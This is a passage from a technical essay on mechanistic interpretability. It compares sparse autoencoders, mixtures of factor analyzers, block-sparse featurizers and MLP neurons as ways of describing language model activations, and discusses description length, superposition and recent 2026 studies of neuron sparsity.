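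*Description length* is the number of bits needed to send an activation, to within an agreed error, to someone who already has the model. For a dictionary, this is the bits for the code (which latents are active and how strongly) plus the bits for the correction that brings the reconstruction within the agreed error. The sender also has to transmit the dictionary once, and those bits are spread across all activations.

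The two measures are closely related. At fine precision, the shortest possible message takes −log₂ p(x) bits, plus a constant that is the same for every model. A message that specifies one particular code can't be shorter on average, because p(x) includes contributions from every code that could have produced x.

Both differ from FVU in how they weigh errors. As long as the error along a direction is above the tolerance, halving it saves one bit, whether that direction holds 90% of the variance or 0.01%. In the second case, FVU would barely change. None of these measures accounts for how much the network uses a direction.

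### Counting the bits

Take activations with 768 dimensions and a variance of 1 in every direction, and allow an error with a variance of 0.1 in each. Sending a Gaussian number with variance v to this precision takes about ½ log₂(v/0.1) bits. Now compare three descriptions:

- a plain Gaussian with no features
- an SAE with 24,576 latents, 48 of them active, and an FVU of 0.20
- a dictionary whose 24,576 directions come in 8,192 blocks of three, with 16 whole blocks active and an FVU of 0.25

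| | Gaussian | SAE | Blocks of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts are active | 0 | 497 | 164 |
| Their coefficients | 1,276 | 168 | 166 |
| Correcting the error | 0 | 384 | 508 |
| Total bits | 1,276 | 1,049 | 838 |

The first row is the log₂ of the number of possible choices, such as the number of ways to pick 48 latents out of 24,576. The blocks reconstruct the activations less accurately than the SAE, but their description is shorter because naming 16 blocks takes far fewer bits than naming 48 latents.

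The comparison should include the Gaussian for the same reason as the earlier tests with control data. If all the variance were in half of the dimensions, the Gaussian would describe the activations in only 830 bits without using sparse features, while an SAE with the same FVU would still need 1,049.

The amount of data also matters. At 16 bits per number, the dictionary takes about 300 million bits. That adds 300 bits per activation if there are a million activations, but only 0.3 bits if there are a billion.

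### The distribution an SAE lacks

The count for the SAE treated all sets of 48 latents as equally likely, so each active latent took about 10 bits. If the message format used the real firing rates, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens would take only 1.3 bits when it fires. Taking into account which latents fire together would shorten the message further. Training an SAE doesn't determine which code distribution to use, so the description length depends on that choice as well as on the SAE.

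Held-out likelihood is even more demanding to compute, because one has to specify the distributions of both the noise and the codes, then add up the probability of every code that could have produced the activation. This sum is infeasible for a large dictionary, so in practice one would have to approximate it.

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, propose one way to fill the gap. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of themes that recur throughout a collection. In their version, a document's vector arises in four steps:

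1. Draw the document's proportions of each topic.
2. Draw a number of contributions, and pick a topic for each according to these proportions.
3. Give each contribution a direction close to its topic's main direction, and a random strength.
4. Add up the contributions and some Gaussian noise.

Finding the most probable topic weights is the same as minimizing the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, given certain assumptions. This equivalence assumes that contributions are numerous and small, that each contribution points exactly along its topic's direction, and that the topics' total strengths are independent. It also assumes that the total strength follows an exponential distribution and that all sets of proportions are equally likely.

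Assuming that all topic proportions are equally likely makes the model a poor account of how sparse codes arise. The largest of 3,072 topics then accounts for only about 0.3% of the total on average, so a typical simulated document has no prominent topics. The usual prior for the L1 penalty has the same problem.

Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are themes that combine to describe an input, not mechanisms for controlling a network. But the derivation can't establish that latents are *not* causes, because it concerns only the distribution of vectors, and two networks could have identical activations but use them differently.

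The experiments test whether SAEs make good topic models. On five text collections, the SAE latents were merged into 50 topics, and a language model tried to spot an unrelated word mixed in with five words from one topic. It succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 45% for topics from the best of eight other topic models and 17% by chance. The vectors represented whole documents or images, so the result gives little evidence about single token positions inside a language model.

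### One region at a time

A *mixture of factor analyzers* has a full distribution from the start. It divides activation space into K regions, each with a centre $\mu_k$ and a few local directions, the columns of a matrix $W_k$. To generate an activation, one picks a region k with probability $\pi_k$, draws a short vector z of standard Gaussian numbers, and computes

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

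where the noise ε is Gaussian and independent across coordinates, with covariance Ψ. The density is then

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal N\big(x \mid \mu_k,\; W_k W_k^\top + \Psi\big)$$

so one can compute the likelihood of any activation directly. Nothing in the model requires an activation to be a sum of features.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted such mixtures to residual-stream activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region, and was fitted to 100 million activations. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions separated sports leagues from government bodies. Others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Themes often extended over several regions. In the mixtures with 8,000 regions, 61% of the 670 regions examined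 shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

The mixtures compared well with public SAEs in three practical tests. In one, Shafran and colleagues split activations into parts and found that 96% of the parts' total length was interpretable in context for the mixtures, and 29% for the SAEs. However, a mixture gives only two parts, a centre and a local offset, whereas an SAE gives dozens, and the parts were judged by different criteria. People judged the offset by whether nearby activations in the same region had something in common, while a language model judged each SAE latent by whether its existing description fitted the text.

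The next test was to find and change a single fact in the network, such as the continent of a city. The mixtures scored 4 to 15 percentage points higher than the SAEs on all eight combinations of task and model. Part of this advantage could arise because the mixtures in this test were trained on the benchmark's own examples. Principal components, which don't assume sparsity, also beat the SAEs on the multiple-choice task in both models. When the Gemma mixture could use only the region centres, it kept its accuracy on facts about cities but fell from 80% to 39% on the multiple-choice task, so the local directions hold useful information.

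In the steering test, moving an activation towards a region's centre usually made the model write about the region's theme more successfully than adding an SAE direction did. The median score roughly doubled in Gemma and rose by about a third in Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. Prompting the model worked better than either method.

Mixtures do better as tools in these tests, but none of the tests measures likelihood or description length. A mixture with 32,000 regions is also large. It has 352,000 vectors (one centre and ten directions per region), which is more than the number of latents in many SAEs.

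### Adding a few subspaces

A *block-sparse featurizer* keeps the sum but changes what it adds up. The dictionary consists of blocks of b directions, and each active block contributes a point from the subspace that its directions span:

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} F_g\, a_g + \varepsilon$$

S is a small set of active blocks, $F_g$ holds the b directions of block g, and $a_g$ is a list of b coefficients, which can be negative. Setting b = 1 gives the ordinary sparse linear model, except for the negative coefficients. A larger block can represent a curved feature as a single unit.

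Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, derive the matching penalty. Suppose each block is active with a small probability π, independently of the others, and its coefficients are then spread evenly over a ball of radius R in b dimensions. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the most probable code minimizes

$$\tfrac12 \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda\,|S|, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(R, b)\right)$$

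where vol(R, b) is the ball's volume and |S| is the number of active blocks. The penalty doesn't depend on how large the coefficients inside an active block are. Rare blocks cost more to use, and so do blocks with more dimensions if R is large.

They compared description lengths on the image model DINOv3, using three versions of the method with 96 settings each. They chose a tolerance by making the activations coarser step by step until the model's performance dropped. Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until the error reached about 20% of the variance, but depth estimation required an error of 10% or less.

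At the 20% tolerance, the version with perpendicular directions inside each block described the activations in fewer bits than the one-direction version at every dictionary size and sparsity level. The best block size was two to four. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, they used only about three on average.

The advantage was less clear for the version closest to an ordinary SAE, where the best block size ranged from one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. Fel and colleagues note that the minima were shallow and that only the general direction of the effect is reliable. Their formula also assigns ½ log₂(1 + v/δ) bits to an error of variance v with tolerance δ. An error exactly at the tolerance still adds half a bit per dimension, up to 384 bits for these 768-dimensional activations, so the formula favors more accurate reconstruction than the tolerance requires. An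 image model may well have more multi-dimensional features than a language model, since position, angle and lighting vary continuously.

### Choosing a region or adding parts

Suppose "red" alone puts an activation at (1, 0) and "circle" alone puts it at (0, 1). Under an additive model, a red circle is at (1, 1). A mixture model with one region for red and another for circle can't reconstruct that point, because it averages the regions' centres, weighting each by the probability that its region produced the activation, and these probabilities add up to 1. If both regions are equally likely, the result is (½, ½). The model would need a third region to represent the red circle correctly.

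Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial data. Each activation was the sum of four components out of 128, half of them lines and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres. They measured how much of a component's variance a single block (or the equivalent part of another model) could reconstruct.

| Method | Variance recovered |
|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
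| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 |
| The mixture's subspaces, added together | 0.88 |
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 0.99 |

The fourth row shows that the mixture had found useful subspaces and failed mainly because it couldn't add them. However, the data were constructed to follow the block-sparse model, so the test shows how the mixture fails when activations are sums but can't establish whether real activations are sums.

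They also compared the two models' description lengths. The mixtures needed long descriptions because they spread small weights over many regions. Keeping only the best region made the description much shorter and hardly affected the reconstruction. The length therefore came largely from encoding weights that the mixture's generating process doesn't use. Under that process, naming one of 32,000 regions takes at most about 15 bits. A fairer comparison would use the mixture's likelihood directly.

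Which model gives the shorter description depends on how freely the parts combine. Suppose there are 100 colours and 100 shapes, all equally strong, and every combination is equally common. An additive dictionary needs 200 directions and 14.3 bits to specify any two of them, while a mixture needs 10,000 regions but only 13.3 bits to specify one. If each direction or region is stored as 768 numbers of 16 bits each, the mixture's total description becomes shorter only after about 120 million activations. If the additive code also uses the fact that each object has exactly one colour and one shape, it too needs only 13.3 bits per activation, and its total description is always shorter.

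If only 150 of the 10,000 combinations ever occur, the mixture needs just 150 regions and 7.2 bits, which is better than the additive model on both counts. Real text is probably somewhere in between, since a language, a topic and a grammatical role can combine quite freely, but the words of a fixed phrase can't. The better model may therefore vary by layer, with a mixture working better than a sum where activations mostly reflect the current token.

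### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

The remaining rival doesn't need a fitted dictionary. Each transformer layer contains an MLP block, which multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and uses a second matrix to write its output into the residual stream. (Newer models also multiply each entry by a second one computed from the same input.) The entries just before the second matrix are the *neurons*. If neuron i has the value $h_i$ and $w_i$ is its column of the second matrix, the output is

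$$h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_n w_n$$

This is the sparse linear model's sum without noise. In Llama 3.1 8B, 14,336 neurons per layer write into 4,096 dimensions, so the dictionary is overcomplete. The open question is whether only a few neurons matter at a time.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that accounts for one behaviour, making a verb agree with its subject. In this model, they ranked all neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between, say, "is" and "are". They kept the top ones and replaced all others with their average values. If m is the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verbs, the kept set has a *faithfulness* of

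$$\frac{m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

which is 1 if the kept neurons reproduce the full network's preference. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, roughly as few units as with SAE latents. Two choices made this possible. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons, which required sets about 100 times larger. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect then closed the remaining gap to SAEs.

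A small set of neurons can account for a singular–plural contrast even if thousands are active in every sentence, because the other neurons keep their average values. This is a different kind of sparsity from the one in the sparse linear model. The sentences also followed four simple templates.

A second experiment used questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

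### How sparse and how readable neurons are

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested sparsity over general text. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the selected experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

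They call this effect modest, but whether it is modest depends on the scale used to measure it. If a model's loss falls as the −0.05 power of training compute, as in the earlier example, a 2.9% increase in loss is equivalent to training with about 44% less compute. The result also doesn't show that the weak neurons are noise. If neuron values followed a Laplace distribution, the strongest 7.8% would contain only about half of the energy, and the weaker neurons would contain the rest.

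Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other parts of the network caused and used them. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages on which it would fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. The simulation is the more convincing test because random text is fairly easy to rule out, but it covers only strong activations.

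Working in an Anthropic research programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to interpret each neuron's output vector in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. The lens links directions to words the model may produce. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both of these unrelated contexts, the neuron adds the token "John".

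In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The lens describes directions by the words they promote, so it is less suited to outputs that don't correspond to words, such as a position in a line. In Shone and Dunlap's companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Readable neurons are therefore useful, but a single one often doesn't capture a whole category.

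### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated things. Polysemanticity and superposition can each occur without the other, though people often treat the first as a sign of the second. For example, two features in a plane might have directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. These directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than dimensions, so there is no superposition, but each coordinate responds to both features. With axes along the feature directions, each coordinate would respond to only one feature.

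Even if each of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer represented exactly one distinct feature, their output directions could not all be orthogonal in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. The features would therefore still be in superposition there.

Nearly all older studies found polysemantic neurons. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. By contrast, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata, who started the GPT-4 project and now works at Goodfire, describes most neurons in Qwen3-32B as having one main job. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs,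 and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The two figures measure different things. For the older one, an explanation had to predict a neuron's values, including the weak ones. The newer one depends mostly on strong activations and counts related uses as one. Cammarata calls his audits preliminary and says the number changes with the threshold for weak activations and what counts as "one thing". The models also differ a lot in size and design, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to the neurons being cleaner.

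He explains the remaining mixtures by proposing that neurons start with one meaning and gradually add others connected to it. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Someone who examined the neuron only at the end of training might think these triggers were unrelated. He argues that researchers also misread the best-known evidence for superposition. An early study of the image network InceptionV1 described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, but he now says that no later part of the network extracts the car feature from that combination.

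This seriously challenges the idea that networks pack unrelated features into neurons arbitrarily. But it concerns the axes of the MLP, and as the Llama example shows, it leaves open whether features overlap in the residual stream.

### The objection from scale

Most of Goodfire's sparsity evidence came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four model families that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

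| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The largest version has 62 layers and needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, so the sum has far more than a few terms, and almost as many as the 5,376 dimensions of the residual stream.

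The original figure also left out a part of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that processes every token. inneratom-ai found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when this part is included, instead of 7.8%. Ranking all neurons together lowered the share to 12% for the same rise in loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, some of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the routing, since each expert receives only certain kinds of tokens. inneratom-ai invited Goodfire to respond, but Goodfire doesn't seem to have published a response by early December 2026.

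The neuron description is longer because so many units are active. Specifying which 320 of 4,096 neurons are active takes about 1,600 bits per layer, compared with about 390 bits for 32 latents out of 65,536. This difference doesn't settle which description is better, because the two describe different vectors and leave different errors. Neurons also have an advantage because their dictionary is already part of the network.

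### Why both pictures could hold

The neuron studies describe values inside MLP blocks, while many SAEs describe the residual stream. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the axes have a special role. The residual stream has no such axes, because one could rotate it and adjust all the matrices that read from or write to it, and the network would compute essentially the same thing. The experiment by Arora and colleagues illustrates the difference, since moving from the neurons to the coordinates of the MLP's output made the required sets about 100 times larger. Even with readable neurons, researchers therefore still need another way to find directions in the residual stream.

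The two descriptions constrain each other because the residual stream is partly a sum of neurons' outputs. Halfway through the largest Gemma 3 model, 31 layers with 4,600 important neurons each have added more than 140,000 contributions. A sum of 60 features can describe the result well only if most of these contributions cancel or line up along a few shared directions. Shone and Dunlap found some evidence that they could line up. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so neurons in different layers can add to the same feature.

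Neurons can also be interpretable without being the right unit of description. In InceptionV1, a group of neurons each detect curves at certain angles. Fel and colleagues found that a single block covers all of these angles as one connected shape. Each neuron has a clear description, but the group represents the angle itself.
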